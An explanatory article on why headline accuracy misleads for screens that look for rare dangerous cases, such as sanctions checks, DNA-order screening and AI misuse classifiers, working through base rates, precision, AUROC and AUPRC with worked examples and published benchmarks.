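# Why headline accuracy misleads when AI screens for rare dangerous cases

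## What does a screen for rare dangerous cases do, and what does its accuracy count?

Banks, exporters, makers of synthetic DNA and AI companies all use automated systems to look for a few dangerous cases among very large numbers of ordinary ones. Such a system, called a *screen*, scores every case and flags those that reach a set threshold, either to refuse them or to send them for review. The *dangerous cases* are the ones the screen is meant to catch, and all the rest are *harmless cases*. Statisticians call dangerous cases positives and harmless cases negatives.

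People usually judge a classifier by its *accuracy*, the share of all cases that it classifies correctly. In its machine-learning course for developers, Google calls accuracy the usual default for generic tasks but advises against it when one class is much rarer than the other. Screens for dangerous cases have about the most extreme imbalance of any classification task. The problem comes from simple counting and has little to do with AI itself.

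### Four settings

Sanctions lists name people and organisations with whom banks may not do business. Banks must by law check every customer against these lists, and failures bring fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for matching records to listed names. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes two kinds of check in its *Sanctions Screening Guidance* for the industry. Customer screening covers the bank's own records, when someone opens an account and at intervals afterwards. Transaction screening covers payments and the parties named in them. Both compare one string of text with another, which is difficult because the same party can appear under different alphabets, spellings, abbreviations and aliases.

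Exporters have to check more than names. In the United States, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, according to industry guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). Checking end users resembles a bank's task, because exporters can search a Consolidated Screening List that combines lists from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury. BIS says a match may mean a strict prohibition, a licence requirement or only a "red flag". End uses are harder to check, since no list of names shows whether a machine part will end up in a missile programme. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* therefore gives examples of suspicious circumstances. Exporters can generally rely on what a customer says unless they see such circumstances, in which case they have to look further.

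Biology laboratories order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. Providers that screen orders compare each sequence with known hazards and check who the customer is. The US health department's guidance, in the Federal Register (2023), uses the term "sequences of concern" for sequences that may contribute to a pathogen's ability to cause disease or to other harm. Many of the largest providers already screen voluntarily, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Under a US government policy of 5 November 2026, researchers with federal funding will have to buy from approved providers that verify customers and screen orders, with the rules taking effect in stages over 340 days, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*,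 the policy will not cover anyone else unless Congress acts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

When AI companies screen conversations, each case is an exchange between a user and a model, and the dangerous cases are attempts to get the model's help with serious harm. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage screen for the company's model, Claude. A probe that takes little compute checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that misuse is rare in real traffic, so most of what such a screen flags is harmless.

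### One case, from score to action

Suppose a man opens a bank account and his name resembles one on a sanctions list. The bank's software compares the two names and produces a score. The public search tool from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, is an example of how such scoring can work. One algorithm compares how the names sound, another compares their characters, and a score of 100 means an exact match. Say the new customer scores 88.

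What happens next depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 85, the customer becomes an *alert*, meaning one flagged case, but at 90 he gets his account and no analyst sees the resemblance. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold and told users to set their own according to their risk assessments and compliance practices. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. A screen's performance figures therefore describe the software at one threshold, and the same software can have quite different figures at another bank.

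The alert then goes to a person. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A level-1 analyst checks whether the man's birth date fits any of those recorded for the listed person, and whether the two names could be spellings of the same name. If the analyst can't rule the match out, the alert moves to a level-2 investigator. The bank opens the account, refuses it or freezes the money only after this review. Almost all of these alerts are false, so the Wolfsberg Group is right that an alert is not by itself an indication of sanctions risk.

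The other settings vary the sequence. In Anthropic's screen, another classifier takes the place of the level-1 analyst. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on that system, explains that the first stage can flag more freely because an exchange it flags is not yet refused. A published false-positive rate for the first stage therefore indicates how much work the second stage gets, while the rate for the whole system indicates how many harmless users are refused.

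### The four outcomes

Every case falls into one of four groups, because it is either dangerous or harmless and the screen either flags it or lets it pass. The table below shows the results of a hypothetical screen on a million cases, 100 of them dangerous. The screen flags 90 of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 90 (true positives, TP) | 9,999 (false positives, FP) | 10,089 |
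| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 989,901 (true negatives, TN) | 989,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All but one of the basic measures are fractions of these counts. The right-hand column below shows the measures for a second screen, which flags nothing.

| Measure | The question it answers | Formula | Invented screen | Screen that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
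| Base rate (prevalence) | What share of all cases is dangerous? | (TP + FN) / all | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy | What share of all cases does the screen classify correctly? | (TP + TN) / all | 99.00% | 99.99% |
| Recall (sensitivity, detection rate) | What share of dangerous cases does it flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | What share of harmless cases does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 0% |
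| Precision | What share of flagged cases is dangerous? | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.9% | undefined |
| Flag rate | What share of all cases does it flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 1.01% | 0% |

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. Both involve false alarms, but they divide by different totals. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people the screen flags, while precision is the share of alerts that point to a real danger. The invented screen looks excellent by its false-positive rate of 1% and terrible by its precision of under 1%, though both are calculated from the same results.

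A company can calculate its flag rate by counting alerts, without knowing which cases are actually dangerous. This makes it the easiest figure to publish, but the flag rate alone doesn't show whether the screen flagged the right cases.

The remaining measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. It is calculated from the scores themselves and needs no threshold. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it equals that probability. The University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* explains to users of medical prediction models that a value near 1 means the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly,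 and a value near 0.5 means they do no better than chance. A screen that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however high its accuracy.

AUROC also stays the same when dangerous cases become rarer, while precision falls. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect impersonation. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing two sets of scores, but a bank can't use it to work out how many analysts to hire.

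### The screen that flags nothing

The right-hand column of the second table shows the basic problem with accuracy. A screen that flags nothing misses all 100 dangerous cases but classifies the other 999,900 correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The invented screen catches 90 of the 100 dangerous cases, yet its accuracy is lower, at 99.00%. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy would pick the screen that flags nothing.

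Splitting accuracy into its parts shows why:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

If 100 cases in a million are dangerous, recall has a weight of one in ten thousand in the accuracy figure. Catching all of the dangerous cases instead of none raises accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and avoiding 100 false alarms raises it by the same amount. Accuracy for this kind of screen is therefore almost exactly the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Most people who are told that a system for finding terrorists' money is 99% accurate think the figure means something else.

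Compared with flagging nothing, each dangerous case that a screen flags adds one correct classification, and each harmless case it flags removes one. A screen is therefore more accurate than one that flags nothing exactly when it flags more dangerous cases than harmless ones, that is, when its precision is above 50%. A sanctions screen whose alerts are almost all false falls far below that threshold, and many screens that are well worth running would also miss it.

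In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the country. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports that Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, missed 23, raised 72 false alarms and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times. Finley announced that he had been right 96.6% of the time. The same year a critic named Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. By the rule above, Finley's 72 false alarms minus his 28 hits gives 44 extra errors in 2,803 forecasts, which is the gap of 1.6 percentage points.

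Finley's forecasts still had real skill, as Stephenson's statistical tests confirm. He caught 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the occasions when none came. Gilbert's objection discredited the accuracy figure, not the forecasts. A modern screen's accuracy is also poor evidence of whether it works, equally so when it is high and when it is below what the screen would score by never raising an alarm.

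### What is different about these four settings

About 2% of Finley's forecasts concerned an actual tornado, far more than the one case in ten thousand in the hypothetical screen. Dangerous cases in the four settings are also rare, but often nobody knows exactly how rare. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends that developers calculate precision over a plausible range of base rates.

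Some of the people a sanctions screen is meant to find hide who they are and what they own. They can also change their behaviour in response to the screen, whereas tornadoes don't respond to forecasts. A recall figure from last year's cases may therefore not hold for this year's.

Accuracy counts a missed dangerous case and a false alarm as equal errors, but hardly anyone who runs a screen would consider them equally bad. For a bank, letting a listed person through breaches sanctions, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time and perhaps annoys a customer. Stephenson makes the same point about missed tornadoes. Still, enough false alarms can end a programme that does catch dangerous cases. The army stopped tornado forecasting in 1887 because it believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado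 Forecasts*.

Finally, a dangerous case that a screen misses often goes unnoticed, unlike most tornadoes. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police ran facial recognition on about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong. Those numbers fill the top row of an outcome table and give a precision of 7%. To fill the bottom row and calculate the recall or exact accuracy, someone would have had to identify the other 167,500 or so people who walked past the cameras.

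## Why are most alerts false when dangerous cases are rare?

The hypothetical screen described earlier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless cases, yet about 99% of its alerts were false because harmless cases far outnumbered dangerous ones. The share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

### The formula for precision

Precision is the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, and recall is the probability that a dangerous case is flagged. Bayes' rule converts one into the other.

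Among all cases, a share equal to base rate × recall is both dangerous and flagged. A share equal to (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate is harmless but flagged anyway. Every alert belongs to one of these two groups, so:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Dividing the harmless group by the dangerous one gives a version that is often easier to use:

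false alarms per real case = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (false-positive rate / recall)

The first fraction depends only on the population and the second only on the screen. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, the first fraction is 99,999, so most alerts will be false unless the screen is good enough to offset it.

Half of a screen's alerts are real when it raises one false alarm for each real case it catches. This happens when the false-positive rate equals recall × base rate / (1 − base rate), which is close to the base rate when dangerous cases are rare and recall is high. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, the screen therefore needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half its alerts to be real. Better recall helps only a little, because doubling it from 50% to 100% halves the false alarms per real case caught, while false-positive rates can differ between screens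 by a factor of thousands.

### A million orders

Suppose a company screens a million orders, ten of them dangerous, using a system with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average, the system flags 9.9 of the dangerous orders and about 10,000 of the 999,990 safe ones. Its accuracy is 99%, but only about ten of its roughly 10,000 alerts are real, a precision of 0.1%.

The next table applies the same screen to a million cases at other base rates.

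| Base rate | Dangerous cases flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | False-positive rate at which half the alerts would be real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Accuracy stays at 99% in every row because the screen correctly classifies 99% of both dangerous and harmless cases, whatever the mix. Precision falls a hundredfold between the last two rows, but the number of alerts hardly changes, so a company that tracked only its flag rate wouldn't notice the drop.

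An alert from this screen still carries a lot of information. In the example with ten dangerous orders, an order has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous before screening. That chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 if the screen flags the order and falls to about 1 in 10 million if it doesn't.

### The argument in computer security

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection systems, which read a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common something is when they judge its probability by intuition. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

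In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the system caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught a more realistic 70%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even if the system caught every intrusion, and Axelsson wrote that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

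He concluded that false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. In published tests, systems that flag unusual behaviour had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude above his requirement. Some systems that look for known attack patterns came close to it, but he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks. He cautioned that proving intrusion detection could not meet the requirement would take as much work as proving that it could.

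The base rate in this argument is an assumption, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so is the choice of what to count. He grouped ten log records into one event, so a hundred false alarms a day is one per 1,000 events but one per 10,000 records. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted as a case. Axelsson recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the number of false alarms that could occur, which avoids much of this problem.

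### Two recent benchmarks

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text in front of an AI model to override its operator's instructions. Detectors for it screen text before it reaches the model. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven of them in *PIDS-Bench*. The best detector they trained themselves, a version of the language model DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.998 on a test set in which 53% of the prompts were attacks.

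Shire and Kim then calculated what precision the same DeBERTa detector would have if attacks were rarer. With 90 harmless prompts for every 10 attacks, precision is 0.893. At 99 to 1 it is 0.431, and at 999 to 1 it is 0.070, or about 13 false alarms for each attack caught. The precision of a detector built on the smaller model DistilBERT falls from 0.813 to 0.038 over the same range. All three DeBERTa figures are consistent with the same recall of about 99% and false-positive rate of about 1.3%. The precision figures are calculated rather than measured on live traffic, and the 999-to-1 mix is an assumption.

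*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) tests phishing detection at several base rates. Phishing sites imitate real ones, often to steal passwords. The team collected about 617,000 phishing and ordinary web pages over 17 months and held back the later ones for testing. They drew 975 test sets from these later pages, at five base rates between 5% and 0.05%. They needed so many because a set with a very low base rate contains only a handful of phishing pages, so results vary widely from one set to the next.

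They also tested on their full benchmark, in which 24% of the pages are phishing. The table shows the average precision of two models when each is set to catch 90% of the phishing pages.

| Base rate | Best model tested | Simple linear model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 97.5% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 59.5% |
| 1% | 54.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.5% | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.05% | 8.9% | 1.5% |

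Solving the formula for the false-positive rate gives about 0.5% to 0.8% for the best model at every base rate, so its precision fell because phishing pages became rarer. The high base rate also made the two models look more alike than they are. At a base rate of 24% both seem usable, but at 0.05% the best model raises about 10 false alarms for each phishing page it catches, and the linear model raises about 66.

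Dalton and colleagues point out that several published phishing detectors were tested on sets that were half phishing, and they attribute most of the field's strong results largely to unrealistic base rates. Even their hardest setting is fairly easy, because one page in 2,000 is dangerous, which is 50 times the base rate in the example of a million orders.

### The same test on different people

The base rate depends on who is being tested, so the same test can be useful in one place and nearly useless in another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated this effect for lie detectors in the United States. It assumed a test with an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. If the police use the test on suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If a security agency uses it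 on employees, one in 1,000 of whom is a serious threat, only 0.4% of those who fail are threats.

The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per real case far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It considered a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected in the field. If that test screened 10,000 employees, including ten spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would still be innocent, depending on the threshold. The council advised the federal government not to rely on polygraphs to screen employees, according to the National Academies' news release *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

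A screen for rare cases can still be precise if its false alert rate is low enough. The facial recognition software in Cardiff had a precision of 7% and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the people it scanned. London's police now report a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That comes to about ten false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the year's deployments, which suggests a precision of around 99%.

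Alerts were more often correct in London because the false-positive rate was thousands of times lower than in Cardiff and well below the base rate. Wanted people were not more common in London, where police made about one arrest per 3,000 faces, compared with one correct match per 1,000 in Cardiff. A strict threshold may explain part of the low false-positive rate, but it would also miss more wanted people. Although the London figures come from the police themselves, they are good evidence that whether most alerts are false depends on the particular rates, not on rarity alone.

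### When a second look is cheap

A screen with a precision of 0.1% may still be worth running. Most fire alarms are false, according to Scientific American, but they inconvenience people only slightly and save lives when there is a fire. In the million-order example, the screen narrows the search to about 10,000 orders and misses almost none of the dangerous ones.

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a study mainly of hospital and consumer-finance data, give a formula for when alerts pay for themselves. They measure the saving as a share of the harm that would occur without any screen:

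saving = recall × (e − k / precision)

Here *e* is the probability that acting on a real alert prevents the harm, and *k* is the cost of acting on one alert divided by the cost of one undetected case. The saving is positive whenever precision exceeds *k* / *e*. If acting on a real alert always prevents the harm, a screen with 0.1% precision produces a saving as long as acting on one alert costs less than a thousandth of the cost of one undetected case.

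At five minutes per alert, the 10,000 alerts would take about 830 hours to review, or 84 hours for each dangerous order found. That time is well spent if the order could have contributed to an epidemic, but probably wasted if the screen is for minor breaches of a company's terms. This estimate excludes the cost of running the screen and assumes that the reviewer examines the thousandth false alert as carefully as the first.

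The argument is much weaker when an alert leads to something worse than a quick look. An employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career, and the National Research Council also identified harms to the agency, including lower morale and good candidates who never apply. A similar but milder dilemma arises in computer security. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals to address this.

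### Adding a second stage

The second look can itself be automatic, as it is in Anthropic's screen for Claude. Suppose a second classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, checks the roughly 10,000 alerts from the example. If it errs independently of the first stage, the results are:

| | Dangerous orders | Harmless orders | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before screening | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
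| Flagged by the first stage | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by both stages | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |

The second stage is no better than the first, but it screens a population in which dangerous orders are about 100 times more common. Reviewers have 109 alerts to read instead of 10,000. Overall recall falls to 89% because a dangerous order must be flagged twice. In theory, a third stage like the second would raise precision to 89%.

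That last figure is doubtful because the multiplication assumes independence, meaning that a harmless order flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other harmless order to be flagged by the second. In practice, false alarms tend to come from *hard negatives*, harmless cases that closely resemble dangerous ones, and a hard negative that one classifier flags is often flagged by the next.

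Suppose 20,000 of the harmless orders in the example are hard negatives. Each stage flags 40% of these and 0.2% of the other harmless orders, so its overall false-positive rate is still about 1%. The first stage raises 8,000 false alarms on hard negatives and about 1,960 on the rest. The second stage also flags 3,200 of those 8,000, but only about four of the 1,960. Precision is then 0.3% instead of 8%, even though the two stages err independently within each group.

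Real detectors show this contrast. The DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections and 48% of harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks. The DistilBERT detector flagged 46% and 48% of those last two sets, and a much simpler detector based on word counts flagged 46% and 33%. All three designs had trouble with the same kinds of text, though these rates don't show how often two detectors flagged the same prompt.

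Stricter thresholds would not remove most of these errors. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32% of the look-alike prompts at 0.9 or higher out of 1. After Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 extra hard negatives, its false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts.

The overlap varies between detectors. One from ProtectAI, trained on other data, flagged only 8% of the public prompts but still flagged 41% of the written ones. A second stage is also more likely to err independently if it uses information that the first stage lacked. For example, when a customer's name resembles a listed one, a bank analyst can use the customer's birth date to rule out a match that comparing the names further could not settle.

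If both stages miss the same dangerous orders, fewer are missed in total, and overall recall in the example could reach 90% instead of 89%. But that gain is small compared with the thousands of extra false alarms that shared errors cause. Anyone evaluating a two-stage screen therefore needs the second stage's false-positive rate on cases the first stage has flagged, which a test on ordinary traffic can't measure.

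## Which measures show what accuracy hides?

Suppose a bank screens a million cases, 100 of them dangerous. Its staff can review 1,000 alerts, which they pick at random. The bank can buy Screen A, which has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, or Screen B, which has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 95 | 70 |
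| False alarms | 49,995 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 6.5% |
| Dangerous cases found in 1,000 reviews | 2 | 65 |

The staff find about 2 dangerous cases with screen A and about 65 with screen B. Screen A flags more of the dangerous cases, but it raises 50 times as many false alarms, so the staff review only 2% of its alerts.

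Screen B happens to have the higher accuracy here, though a screen that flags nothing would be more accurate than either. Balanced accuracy, a common substitute, is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged. Screen A scores higher on this measure because it gives dangerous and harmless cases equal weight as groups, even though the harmless group is 10,000 times larger.

The number of dangerous cases found per thousand reviews is precision multiplied by 1,000. It is the easiest of these measures to turn into a staffing plan, but it leaves out dangerous cases the screen never flagged. A screen that flags only the most blatant case in the million has perfect precision and misses the other 99, so the figure needs to be reported with recall.

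Screen B's advantage also depends on how many alerts the bank's staff can review and how they choose them. If they could review about 37,000 alerts, screen A would match screen B, and with 50,000 reviews they would find all 95 of the cases screen A flags. Staff might also do much better with screen A if they started with the highest scores instead of picking at random. The two screens could be the same software at two thresholds. Any measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, would then be identical for both and couldn't help the bank choose.

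### F1

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low unless both are high. A screen that flags nothing scores zero. This is an improvement on accuracy, which would be high for the same screen because dangerous cases are rare.

Very different screens can have the same F1 score. With 100 dangerous cases, a screen with 90% recall and 10% precision finds 90 of them and raises 810 false alarms. A screen with 10% recall and 90% precision finds 10 and raises about one false alarm. Both have an F1 of 0.18, although few operators would consider them equally good. F1 also falls as dangerous cases become rarer, even if the screen stays the same.

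*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures by two standards: whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either describes the model's statistical performance or properly weighs the consequences of its errors. Only F1 failed both.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

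AUROC measures how well the scores rank dangerous cases above harmless ones. It averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate, and most of those rates are too high for a real screen to use. A bank that can review 1,000 alerts per million cases needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or less, which is the leftmost thousandth of the ROC curve. A high AUROC may come almost entirely from the rest of the curve.

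A precision-recall curve instead plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it, *AUPRC*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the base rate for a random one, so whether a given value is good depends on the base rate. *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart recordings, gives the example of an AUPRC of 0.60, which is 12 times the chance level if 5% of cases are positive but only 1.2 times if half are.

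Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, made an influential case for precision-recall curves. When harmless cases are very numerous, a large change in the number of false alarms barely changes the false-positive rate but changes precision a great deal. They also proved that precision-recall and ROC curves contain the same information, and that if one model's curve lies entirely above another's in one plot, it does in the other too. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross.

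When the curves do cross, AUROC and AUPRC can disagree drastically. Davis and Goadrich compared two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second had an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranking put more than half of the positives near the top, which affects precision far more than it affects AUROC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated the effect of imbalance in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They tested a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then raised the number of negatives to 10,000. The ROC curve didn't change, but at 50% recall, precision fell from about 75% to about 25% because false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600.

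They also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, on a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program had a lower AUROC of 0.772 but a higher AUPRC of 0.106, so a biologist who could check only the top candidates might well prefer it.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, disputed the common conclusion that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They proved that AUROC and AUPRC weight false alarms differently. One can calculate AUROC by setting the threshold at the score of each dangerous case in turn, averaging the false-positive rates, and subtracting that average from 1. The calculation for AUPRC is the same, except that one first divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold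 and multiplies it by the share of cases that are harmless. Few cases are flagged at strict thresholds, so false alarms among the highest scores count for much more in AUPRC.

The difference is clear when only one case in a million is dangerous. If a better model moves that case from second place to first in the ranking, average precision, a standard approximation of AUPRC, rises from 0.5 to 1. If it moves the case from place 50,001 to 50,000, average precision rises by less than a billionth. AUROC rises by about one millionth either way.

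McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the model is for, not on how rare the positives are. In early cancer screening, a missed case is very harmful, so doctors will use a low threshold. The mistakes that matter are then the cancers with low scores, and AUPRC gives these the least weight. AUPRC suits searches where false positives are expensive and only the top few candidates count, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

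They also argue that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair. If positives are much more common in one group than in another, it tends to improve performance mainly for the group with more positives. In one simulation, with base rates of 5% and 1%, AUROC fell for the group with the 1% rate. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the effect grew as the difference between the rates increased.

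McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source. Papers that wrongly attributed the claim most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had argued that the curve is more informative, but not that the area under it is a better way to choose a model.

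Researchers still disagree about AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues side with McDermott and see no reason to call it misleading, arguing that how rare a disease is has no bearing on how serious an error is. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still describes precision-recall curves as often more informative for skewed data, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC when the share of false alerts must be limited.

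The two sides agree about the mathematics, but Saito and Rehmsmeier were mostly concerned with what a reader learns from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues were concerned with choosing between models by a single number. For screens, the right measure depends largely on whether the operator can use a low threshold. A DNA company that can automatically recheck every flagged order may be able to, and McDermott's advice then applies. A bank that can do only 1,000 reviews can't, however harmful a missed case is, so the order of the highest scores matters most. AUPRC is closer to that bank's needs, but it still averages over many thresholds the bank won't use. The precision-recall curve is more useful because the bank can read off the precision at the recall it wants.

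The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is also easy to overestimate. Precision doesn't change in a straight line between two points on the curve, so joining distant points with a straight line can greatly inflate the area. In an example by Davis and Goadrich, this method gave an AUPRC of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

### Measures for the thresholds a screen can use

*Partial AUROC* is the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with false-positive rates below 0.1%. It leaves out irrelevant thresholds, but it also loses AUROC's simple meaning, and its size depends on how much of the curve the developer includes. For a model that predicts ovarian cancer, Van Calster and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.91 and a partial AUROC of 0.14 for recall above 80%. The second figure is easy to misread as very poor because its maximum is 0.20 rather than 1.

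Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is easier to understand. It is the share of dangerous cases a screen catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag, say, one harmless case in 1,000. It also allows a fair comparison between screens A and B, whose published recalls of 95% and 70% were measured at different false-positive rates. For rare cases, though, the fixed rate has to be far below 1% to be useful, and measuring recall at such a low rate takes a very large set of harmless cases.

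Developers can also hold recall at a set level and report precision. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The organisers ranked systems from eleven teams by precision at 90% recall. They tested the systems on 26,408 images, 12% of which showed early cancer, and then resampled the set to one cancer image per 100 normal ones, a ratio they considered realistic.

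The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. Its precision at 90% recall was 32% on the full set but 3.5% at the realistic ratio, where no team reached 4%. A different team had the highest AUPRC at that ratio.

On its own validation images, another team's model had an accuracy of 97.25% and an F1 of 0.71, but it caught 66% of the cancers. When the team lowered the decision threshold to catch 90%, precision dropped from 78% to 9%.

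Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing recall in advance. A requirement to find at least 90% of cancers, for example, can lead to very different thresholds depending on the model and the base rate, and some of those thresholds may cause more harm than the extra cancers found would justify. The same objection applies to a fixed false-positive rate, unless it reflects a real limit such as the number of available reviewers.

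### Recalculating precision for a stated base rate

Test sets usually contain far more dangerous cases than real traffic does. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct for this by giving false alarms a different weight:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + *c* × FP), where *c* = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate in the test set and π₀ is a reference base rate the developer chooses. The result is the precision the screen would have at π₀.

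Suppose a developer tests screen B on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless cases. The screen flags 700 of the dangerous cases and one harmless case, for a precision of 99.9%. For a reference rate of one in 10,000, *c* is 9,999, and the calibrated precision is 6.5%, as in the bank's example. The same calibration lowers screen A's precision from 95% to 0.19%. The test is also fragile, because a second false alarm would have cut screen B's calibrated precision to 3.4%.

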